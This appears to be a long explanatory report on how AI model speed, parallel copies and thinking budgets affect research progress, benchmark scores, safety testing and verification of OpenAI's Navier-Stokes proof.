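OpenAI's fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force pushes it. Fefferman's statement of the prize problem offers four routes to the prize, and the two that involve a breakdown, C and D, allow an outside force. OpenAI claims both. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a fluid pushed by a force satisfies the prize problem, and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of doubt. Since C and D allow a force, the objection doesn't undermine the claim to have solved the official problem, although the result left open whether a fluid can blow up without one.

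On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims such an unforced blowup. Two days later, Hindustan Times reported that they had not yet released a file of numerical data needed to check a key step.

The Clay Mathematics Institute said on 11 September that the problem addressed by OpenAI's proof had "apparently been settled" and promised a "deliberately unhurried" review. Its rules require a proof to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians before the institute considers a prize.

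In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. For example, one estimate needs four extra derivatives of a function in the written proof and five in the Lean code. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

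*Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, a UA.News article of 2 December relaying a BBC report, said that people had not yet verified OpenAI's solution as confidently as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November. The theorem thus has strong support from Lean, but people have not yet fully reviewed its written proof, and Clay has made no award.

### What coordination costs

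Copies that don't communicate often duplicate each other's work. If 100 copies each choose at random among 100 equally promising approaches, they will try only about 63 of them. Real copies probably cover fewer, because they favor the same approaches. A coordinator could assign one approach to each copy, but would need a list of them first. OpenAI encouraged its groups to explore different approaches and gave them different versions of the problem, though it hasn't published how much work they still repeated.

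Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so a hundred of them know much less than a hundred independent experts. Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent voters:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.2, measured over many problems, then 100 copies are worth about five independent voters, and adding more copies cannot make them worth more than five. Using different models or different instructions may help by lowering the correlation.

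Shared text can spread errors too. To save tokens, Al-Khalili and colleagues had a model write one opening of up to 2,048 tokens, then branch into 32 continuations at the point where it was least confident. With Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME, this used 30% fewer tokens than 32 separate chains and scored slightly higher, at 81.8%. But on the GPQA science questions, a version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 62.1% with branching, down from 66.9%. A mistake in the opening might explain the drop, since all 32 continuations inherit it. ThreadWeaver has a similar weakness, because a wrong assumption in its outline reaches every thread.

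Messages let copies correct each other, but they take time to write and read. In the Navier–Stokes run, agents sent 2.7 million messages, about 270 each, or one every 20 minutes. If messages averaged 100 tokens and every agent had read all of them, each would have read 270 million tokens, about 20 times as many as it wrote. Most agents almost certainly saw only a small fraction of the messages.

A group therefore has to decide when to share as well as what. OpenAI let its groups work separately for some time before passing ideas between them. Earlier sharing might have saved repeated work, but it could also have led every group to adopt the same mistaken idea.

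## When does faster thinking fail to speed up the work?

Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to fix a bug, six generating text and four waiting for tests and searches. On a service that generates tokens 14 times as fast, the six minutes shrink to 26 seconds, but the tests and searches still take four minutes. The job now takes just under four and a half minutes, so it runs 2.3 times as fast.

### Amdahl's law for a whole task

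Amdahl's law applies to faster generation as well as to parallel copies. If generation takes up a share f of the original time and becomes k times as fast:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

If an agent spends 60% of its time thinking (f = 0.6) and that thinking becomes 14 times faster (k = 14), the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.043), or about 2.3. The agent spends the other 40% waiting for things such as a website to respond, code to compile and run, an experiment to finish, or a colleague to reply.

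| Share of time spent generating | Speed-up if generation is 14 times as fast | Speed-up if generation is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 6.1 | 10 |
| 98% | 11 | 50 |

Each increase in output speed also makes the next one less valuable. After the fourteenfold increase, the agent in the example spends only about 10% of its time generating text. Doubling the output speed again would shorten the whole job by only about 5%.

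The law assumes that the agent does the same thinking and waiting as before. But a user might let it think for longer, and better thinking can reduce the waiting. An agent that works out the cause of a fault before changing any code may need to run the tests twice instead of ten times. GPT-6 Astra's low cost at max effort on ARC Prize's games may be another example.

### Cerebras's end-to-end tests

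Cerebras ran two tests of how much Ultrafast shortens whole tasks. In the one it promotes most, GPT-5.6 Sol answered the 2,500 expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam in 11 hours and 11 minutes. The comparison system took 78 hours and 27 minutes, seven times as long, but Er discloses that it was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 running in Anthropic's own software. The ratio therefore also reflects how much each model writes and how its software handles tools, so it doesn't measure how much time Ultrafast saves compared with standard Sol.

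The second test is a fairer comparison because it used the same effort setting and software at both speeds. Cerebras ran Sol on GDPval, a set of office tasks, at standard speed and on Ultrafast. Sol finished the tasks 5.6 times as fast on Ultrafast, and Er reports no loss of quality.

Amdahl's law can be turned around to estimate how much of the original time went on generation:

f = (1 − 1 ÷ 5.6) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ 14) ≈ 0.88

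If Ultrafast was 14 times as fast, generation took about 88% of the original time, and the other 12% cut the overall speedup from 14 times to 5.6. If it was only six or seven times as fast, as Artificial Analysis's speeds suggest, generation took 95% or more. Either way, these tasks suit a fast model unusually well, probably because they consist mostly of writing and involve few slow tools.

### Where an agent's time goes

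Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed ten agent applications in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*. In five of them, tools and other parts outside the language model took more time than the model or about as much. An agent that operates a desktop computer spent over 70% of its time in the simulated desktop, and one that does machine-learning research spent 90% of its time running experiments.

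Other studies found that the model took more of the time. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), it took 71% to 98%. *SPORK* (2026) found that waiting for tools took 16% to 37% of the time on three sets of tasks. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026), tools took 13% to 48%, and the software that runs the agent took up to another 9%. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), tools took 39% of the time on coding tasks and 62% on questions that required searching a local collection of documents.

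*AgentCgroup* (2026) reports one of the lowest shares of total time spent on the model in coding tasks, 40% to 45%. Its total also includes startup time for the agent and its isolated workspace, which made up 31% to 48%. A developer who keeps a workspace open would avoid much of that startup time.

The table applies the law to some of these figures. The results are upper limits because the model's share of the time includes reading input, which faster output doesn't shorten.

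| Task | Time outside the model | Highest speed-up with generation 14 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research (Chang and colleagues) | 90% | 1.1 |
| Operating a desktop (Chang and colleagues) | over 70% | 1.4 |
| Coding, including start-up (*AgentCgroup*) | 55–60% | 1.6–1.7 |
| Coding (*Not All AI Agents Are Equal*) | at least 39% | 2.3 |
| Web research (*SPORK*) | at least 37% | 2.4 |
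| Various agent tasks (*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*) | 2–29% | 2.9–11 |

The studies disagree partly because they used different tasks, models and machines. Chang and colleagues point out that the same application can seem limited by its model if the model is slow, or by its tools if the tools are slow. Most of these measurements come from models running at ordinary speeds. On a service like Ultrafast, tools would take a larger share of the total time in all of them.

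Some waits are also much longer than average. In the web research tasks that *SPORK* measured, half of the tool calls finished within 1.2 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more. At 750 tokens per second, a model could write over 50,000 tokens in that time. *TraceLab* (2026) examined 253,391 tool calls by Codex. They took 418 hours in total, and for 78 of those hours the tools weren't running. The study suggests that some of that time was spent waiting for approval of a command, but its data can't separate approvals from technical delays.

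Engineers can also speed up the tools. In one commercial search application, Chang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the distinct queries accounted for two thirds of all searches. Storing the results for reuse cut the total time spent searching by 19%, but this method can't help when the system needs the result of an experiment that hasn't been run yet.

OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. It expects Ultrafast to let them do this several times in a working day. That is plausible if the model spends most of the night searching, querying data and writing. But if the experiments take up 90% of a ten-hour night, the same share as for the research agent, the batch would still take about nine hours.

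### From code to finished software

Finishing a task is often only one step towards a product for an agent. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, as they adopted AI tools. The study covered autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. The table shows the estimated combined effect of all three.

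| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think people became the bottleneck, because developers still had to review the changes and prepare each release.

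They express this as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort at each stage, so more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. For example, in a standard formula with this elasticity and equal weight on both inputs, doubling the AI's output while human effort stays the same raises the combined output by 21%, and even unlimited AI output raises it by only 26%. Amdahl's law, which adds up the time each step takes, has the same mathematical form with an elasticity of 0.5. Its limit in this example would be a gain of 100%, so the estimate implies a tighter bottleneck than Amdahl's law does.

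Developers weren't assigned AI tools at random, and those who adopted them may have been about to become more productive anyway. To reduce this problem, Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and found no difference between the two groups' trends before adoption. Counting releases may understate the gain, because a version with twenty improvements counts the same as one with two.

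App store data is some evidence against that last explanation. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 on Apple's and Google's stores and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen on any of the four marketplaces studied. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains might be larger.

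### Can thinking replace experiments?

Experiments are among the slow steps in research, and people have argued for years about how far thinking can replace them. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that greater intelligence alone would solve problems such as ageing. His 2008 essay *Thinkism* argues that nobody can work out how cells age purely by reasoning about what is already known. Someone has to do the experiments, which can go no faster than the biological processes they measure in cells, animals and patients.

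Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of this in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much a little more intelligence would help if everything else stayed the same. He expects the speed of the physical world, missing data, human institutions and the laws of physics to limit these returns at first. But he thinks intelligent systems would gradually get around many of the limits, for example by inventing better instruments and running more experiments in parallel. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

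Amodei's argument is strongest where researchers have been running the wrong experiments or too few of them. A tenfold gain still seems optimistic in any field where the necessary experiments take years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a further delay of decades after an invention works, because people and organisations have to change how they operate before it has much effect.

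AI research avoids many of these delays because its experiments run on computers. If fast AI researchers find better training methods, those methods produce better AI researchers, who find further improvements. But many of the experiments involve training models, and faster thinking doesn't make the chips train them any faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of models.

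Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat this as another question about substitution. If better thinking can replace computing power, for instance by getting the same information from a smaller experiment, many AI researchers could keep accelerating progress on a fixed supply of chips. But if testing each idea requires a large experiment, the acceleration will stop once the chips are all in use. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well one can replace the other from how companies responded to changing prices, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, the result was inconclusive.

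Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI models will become central to developing new ones, but expects progress to be closer to linear than accelerating. It argues that companies lose more effort to friction and repetition as they add agents and computing power.

### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to help researchers before progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. One round of the feedback works like this:

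1. A new model scores one point higher on the ECI.
2. Researchers who use it get more done, say 15% more.
3. That work improves algorithmic efficiency, which means that developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so 15% more effort should eventually bring about 15% more efficiency.
4. According to past data, a 15% gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 × 0.15 ≈ 1 point to the next model's score.

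At 15%, each point pays for the next one. Below that, the acceleration dies out, and above it, progress speeds up.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when there was only weak evidence that AI helped engineers at all. Each point therefore multiplied productivity by the sixteenth root of 4, a gain of about 9%, which is well below 15%.

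The 9% estimate may be too high, because it relies on self-reported productivity and because engineers' work is only part of research. But it's an average over the whole period, and recent gains may have been larger. For example, if productivity rose from two to four times its original level over the last four points, each of those points added 19%.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they calculate. Faster growth in research effort would raise it again, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months. The calculation shows which quantities matter, but it is too sensitive to its inputs to settle the dispute.

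Its conclusion also covers only the present. In a METR note (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill write that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Such an acceleration can also begin and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two procedures, and AI can improve only one of them. As that one gets cheaper, the other accounts for a growing share of the cost, just as tool waits take up a growing share of an agent's time when its model gets faster. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, so it could speed up coding and mathematics while other work continues to progress slowly.

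### Measurements from inside Anthropic

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that handing AI development to AI is speeding up its work, though its models can't yet design their own successors. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Campbell (2026) reports a later figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Neither figure measures how fast the models improve, and the GitHub study shows that lines of code can increase far more than finished products.

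Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI, roughly a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5 had not crossed this threshold and was "not close to substituting for" its research staff. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, later reviewed the company's August risk report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

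METR published a separate study of Anthropic's pace on the same day, 5 November. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, an Argentine newspaper report, says METR had access to internal data and staff from August to October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It gave a range of 1.3 to 3 after allowing for other uncertainties. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research and found that growth in computing power did not explain it.

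This finding counts against the view that bottlenecks would keep AI from noticeably speeding up AI research. But the gain is much smaller than some employees reported in informal polls in October, when they said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Even a speedup that large for everyone could have made progress only 1.9 times as fast, if the affected tasks had originally taken about half of the time. More likely, the employees overestimated, since people find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without help.

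METR's estimate has weaknesses. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, where AI probably improves fastest, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period used for comparison. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine most of the case. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying the details would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

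In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the study as a sign that fully automated AI research could be less than a year away, though he calls this a naive extrapolation. He notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A pace that has doubled once could settle at the new level if AI has already taken over the work it does best. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues allows for that outcome.

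The study also doesn't show how much of the gain came from speed. Anthropic's researchers had better models in October 2026 than a year earlier and could run more copies of them. Either change could have accelerated their work even if each copy had generated tokens no faster.

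## What does a test score mean when thinking time can be changed?

METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models improve comes from test scores, and a model's score depends on how much thinking the testers allow. Several recent studies, including *AlphaDiana* (2026), vary the allowance and measure how the score changes. *Engagement Process* (2026), for example, compares two versions of a model, one trained with answers of up to 8,000 tokens and the other with up to 16,000. They score 78.6% and 78.2% respectively when correct answers of any length count, but 28.4% and 3.7% when only correct answers within 1,000 tokens count.

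A full description of a model's ability would therefore be a curve that gives its score at each thinking budget. A published score is one point on this curve. If the curve is still rising at that point, the model could score higher with a larger budget.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports such curves, measured at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The table shows how much six leading models gained, on average, when their budgets rose from the usual level to a much higher one.

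| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

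The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased software scores by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

The method also favours large budgets. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was correct, so these curves can't fall even if the model later abandons a right answer. In half of the attempts, the model also received feedback on whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, this feedback nearly doubled the gain, from 8.3 points to 15.5. Hackers get similar feedback because an attack either works or doesn't, but doctors often get none on a difficult diagnosis.

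### Limits on tokens, money and time

Testers can limit tokens, money or wall-clock time, and their choice can change which system scores higher. Suppose a test compares two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. One runs on OpenAI's Standard service, at 54 tokens per second and $30 per million output tokens. The other runs on the Fast service, at 2.5 times the speed and twice the price. The table excludes input costs.

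| Limit | Tokens on Standard | Tokens on Fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 cents | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| One minute | 3,240 | 8,100 |

On a problem where more reasoning helps, the copies tie under the token limit, Standard wins under the money limit, and Fast wins under the time limit.

Rankings of real systems change in the same way. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed agents that operate a desktop computer. On the OSWorld test, the open model Kimi K3 matched GPT-6 Astra's score but took 4.4 times as long per task. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash equalled the best score, 91.6%, in about the same time as Astra, but cost $0.11 per task while Astra cost $0.71. Claude Opus 5 scored 87.6% but took 86 seconds per task, compared with 127 for Astra's best run. On a harder version of the test, Gemini fell well behind Astra, so a ranking by cost or speed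 also depends on the tasks.

Deadlines can reverse the ranking of two settings of one model. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) simulates a laboratory where a model decides whether to accept or reject a sample, and the software rejects the sample if the answer comes too late. Claude Haiku 5.5 made much better decisions in its thinking mode than in its fast mode when there was no deadline. With 2.1 seconds per decision, the thinking mode delivered less than half as much value as the fast mode.

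The model had thought longest about the samples for which thinking was most useful, so the late answers were worth about five times as much as the punctual ones. This means that testers can't just multiply the average value of an answer by the share that arrives on time. Suppose answers are worth 0.2 on average and half arrive on time:

predicted value = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

If punctual answers are worth 0.05 and late ones 0.35, the average is still 0.2, but the laboratory gets much less:

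actual value = 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025

In a smaller repeat, the researchers found the same kind of overestimate but didn't reproduce the ranking of the two modes. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose fast mode already made good decisions, they detected no clear effect of the deadline.

A time limit also makes the score depend on the provider's machines. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on one graphics chip and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. Total throughput tripled, but the share of answers in thinking mode that met a 45-second deadline dropped from 79.2% to 1.4%.

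Models also track time poorly. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) describes negotiations between pairs of agents. When the agents were given a real-time deadline only at the start, a version of GPT-5.1 closed 4% of its deals. Updates on the remaining time raised this to 32%. With a limit on turns instead of time, the model closed nearly all of its deals, so its low score under the real-time deadline did not come from an inability to negotiate.

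### People and agents with the same time limits

METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research tasks. The agents outscored the experts under short time limits but fell behind them under long ones. Those agents are long out of date, but a newer comparison found a similar pattern over several days.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, studied open-ended tasks, such as packing shapes tightly, in which a solution can keep improving. They measured progress in Elo points, a rating system from chess in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Their baseline is an agent that learns nothing between attempts and simply keeps its best result. If one side makes n such attempts and the other makes m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best. The first side therefore wins with odds of n to m, which gives it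 a lead of

400 × log₁₀(n ÷ m) Elo points

Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds 400 points on any task of this kind. Several of the four agents in the study initially gained more than 400 points from a tenfold increase in tokens. At the largest budgets, around 100 million tokens, all four gained less, so an agent would do better to start again than to continue. On one packing puzzle, three separate sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat both one long session and ten short ones.

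Liu and colleagues also compared agents with past contestants in a programming competition. The agents made little progress after the first day, while the ten best contestants kept improving and overtook them within days. The researchers treat this as evidence that people, unlike current agents, learn from a problem as they work on it. But these ten came from a larger field, and if the researchers chose them by final placing, the comparison favours people who improved late.

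### The Erdős problems at $300 each

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of them still unsolved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 that were open in August 2026, chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom because he considered them important and difficult. A model gets one attempt at each, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time, and must write a proof or disproof that Lean accepts.

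GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none. Astra's solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours, which is about $15 per hour. At that rate, Astra would use up its $300 budget in about 20 hours, long before the time limit. A faster service at the same price per token would only use up the budget sooner.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent software. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems. Solutions to the three additional problems cost $363 to $1,384 each. In total, the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, so the average cost per solved problem rose from about $10,000 to $44,000. Astra failed at most of the other problems after two to five attempts each.

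Epoch AI changed the setup as well as the budget and tried some problems more often than others, so these attempts don't isolate the effect of the budget on the score. They still show why the official score of 3% should be reported with its $300 limit.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. OpenAI may have had better models as well as larger budgets, so spending alone may not explain the rise from 5 to 17.

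### Two scores for one model on one day

The software that connects a model to a test, often called a harness, can affect the score as much as the budget does. On ARC Prize's games, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that keeps the model's hidden reasoning. The higher score also cost less, at $18,817 instead of $26,098. On games Astra solved with both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the second was about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens.

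Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, so the score it produces is closer to what an OpenAI customer could get.

Much of the news coverage mixed scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. It says the site's own launch coverage made this mistake. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%.

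### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, has "time" in its name but doesn't measure how long a model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
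2. It runs a model six times on each task and records how often it succeeds.
3. It fits a curve to these results and finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

So a model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The model typically works several times as fast as a person on the tasks it completes. METR doesn't publish exact running times because they depend heavily on the provider and the agent software.

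Parallel copies don't lengthen the time horizon just by doing more work. Solving a thousand separate one-hour problems still counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times. Moving the model to a faster service wouldn't lengthen the horizon either, unless METR's time limit had been cutting attempts short. METR limits both tokens and time, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens.

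But a larger budget can lengthen the horizon. AISI calculates a similar horizon for cybersecurity tasks, using an 80% chance of success instead of 50%. For the leading models, it rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set is 12 hours, according to an earlier AISI post.

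Progress also looks faster at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of it. AISI found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A 60% steeper trend would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months.

### Budgets in safety tests

Governments and developers test whether a model could help someone carry out a serious attack. These tests can be falsely reassuring if the model is limited to too few tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If a developer's rules required extra safeguards above a 20% success rate, the test with 2 million tokens would not show that the model needed them.

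AISI's measurements suggest that this could happen. AISI and the security firm Irregular found that models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. In another test, models attack a simulated network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in such simulations, performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens.

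AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and uses very large budgets for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether increasing the budget still lets a model complete harder tasks. Some other organisations publish the limits they use, but AISI says the practice isn't consistent.

Developers also have more commercial reason to search for settings that raise a model's score on a test like ARC Prize's games than on a test of dangerous abilities. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly on the games, OpenAI examined the test setup and published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

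When a developer adds a faster service, it has good reason to reassess dangers that depend on how quickly the model can act, even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose an attack needs a million output tokens in sequence. Generating them takes about five hours at 54 tokens per second and 22 minutes at 750, so defenders who need an hour to respond could interrupt the attack only at the slower speed. Repeating a test limited only by tokens would add little. If Ultrafast changes only the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, as Cerebras says, such a test should give the same result there as on the standard service.

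### The cost of larger budgets

The main objection to large budgets is that few testers can afford them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, but the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because new records required larger models and longer reasoning. For example, if the price per token falls tenfold but a better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the test costs ten times as much.

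Some models cost thousands of dollars to run on a single coding benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues warn that this shuts out university researchers and leaves testing to private firms, which publish only part of their data. They want testers to report costs alongside scores. They link about half of the measured progress on the GPQA science questions to higher spending. But in a separate sample of only seven record-setting models, adjusting for cost made no difference.

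Falling prices also make old safety tests less reliable. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, a result that cost $1,384 this year would cost about $140 to $280 next year. An attacker who can't afford a dangerous result today might be able to buy it before the assessment is two years old.

Large safety tests may still be affordable for the organisations that run them. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. If that average held for five attempts at each of the 71 cyber tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' study, testing one model would cost about $3,550. Comparing twenty models would cost a university group about $71,000.

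Large budgets can also be unrealistic or wasteful. A company choosing a model for customer service should test it with the few seconds and cents it will spend on each reply. *AlphaDiana* rescored agents' attempts at reasoning problems as if they had faced shorter time limits. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and test, at least one shorter limit preserved 99% or more of the original accuracy. Testers could have stopped those attempts earlier, though a different method might have made better use of the extra time.

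Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, this cost is high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as testers pay for attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point gives a sensible budget for estimating what an attack would normally cost. But a government or a rich criminal group might spend more, so a test that stops there can miss what they could achieve.

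Testers can also save money by using fewer tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues found that 50 of OSWorld's 295 tasks were enough to rank agents in nearly the same order, which cut testing time by about 85%. This works less well when successes are rare, because a small sample can miss them. A random sample of 11 Erdős problems would probably have included neither of the two that Astra solved within the limit. AISI hopes to predict results at large budgets from cheaper tests, but when a model always fails a task at 10 million tokens, testers learn little about whether it would succeed at 50 million.

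## How can reasoning be judged when there is too much to read?

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 97.5 billion English words. For someone who reads 238 words per minute and works 2,000 hours a year:

97.5 billion words ÷ 238 words per minute ≈ 410 million minutes, or 6.8 million hours

6.8 million hours ÷ 2,000 hours per year ≈ 3,400 years

Nobody needs to read all of this to judge the proof, which is 166 pages long according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). If each page has roughly 400 words, a person could read the proof once in under five hours. Checking it takes far longer. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that researchers noticed only after two weeks of detailed work that the written proof and the Lean proof don't match.

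### What Lean guarantees

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, much as "whole number" is a type in an ordinary programming language. A proof is a value of that type. A small program called the kernel checks that the value has that type, which amounts to checking every step of the proof. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how long it is or how quickly a model produced it.

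A person who wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore skip the proof and read only the statement and the definitions it uses. They should also check the assumptions, because a Lean author can add new axioms or leave gaps marked "sorry", both of which Lean can list. A fault in the kernel could still let a bad proof through, but people can recheck the proof with an independently written kernel.

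Lean can't check whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, is the claim that no positive cube is the sum of two positive cubes, and likewise for higher powers. If someone forgets to write "positive", the statement becomes false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean will accept a disproof of it even though the actual theorem is true. Lean's conventions can cause less obvious mistakes. It defines any number divided by zero as zero, and 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean.

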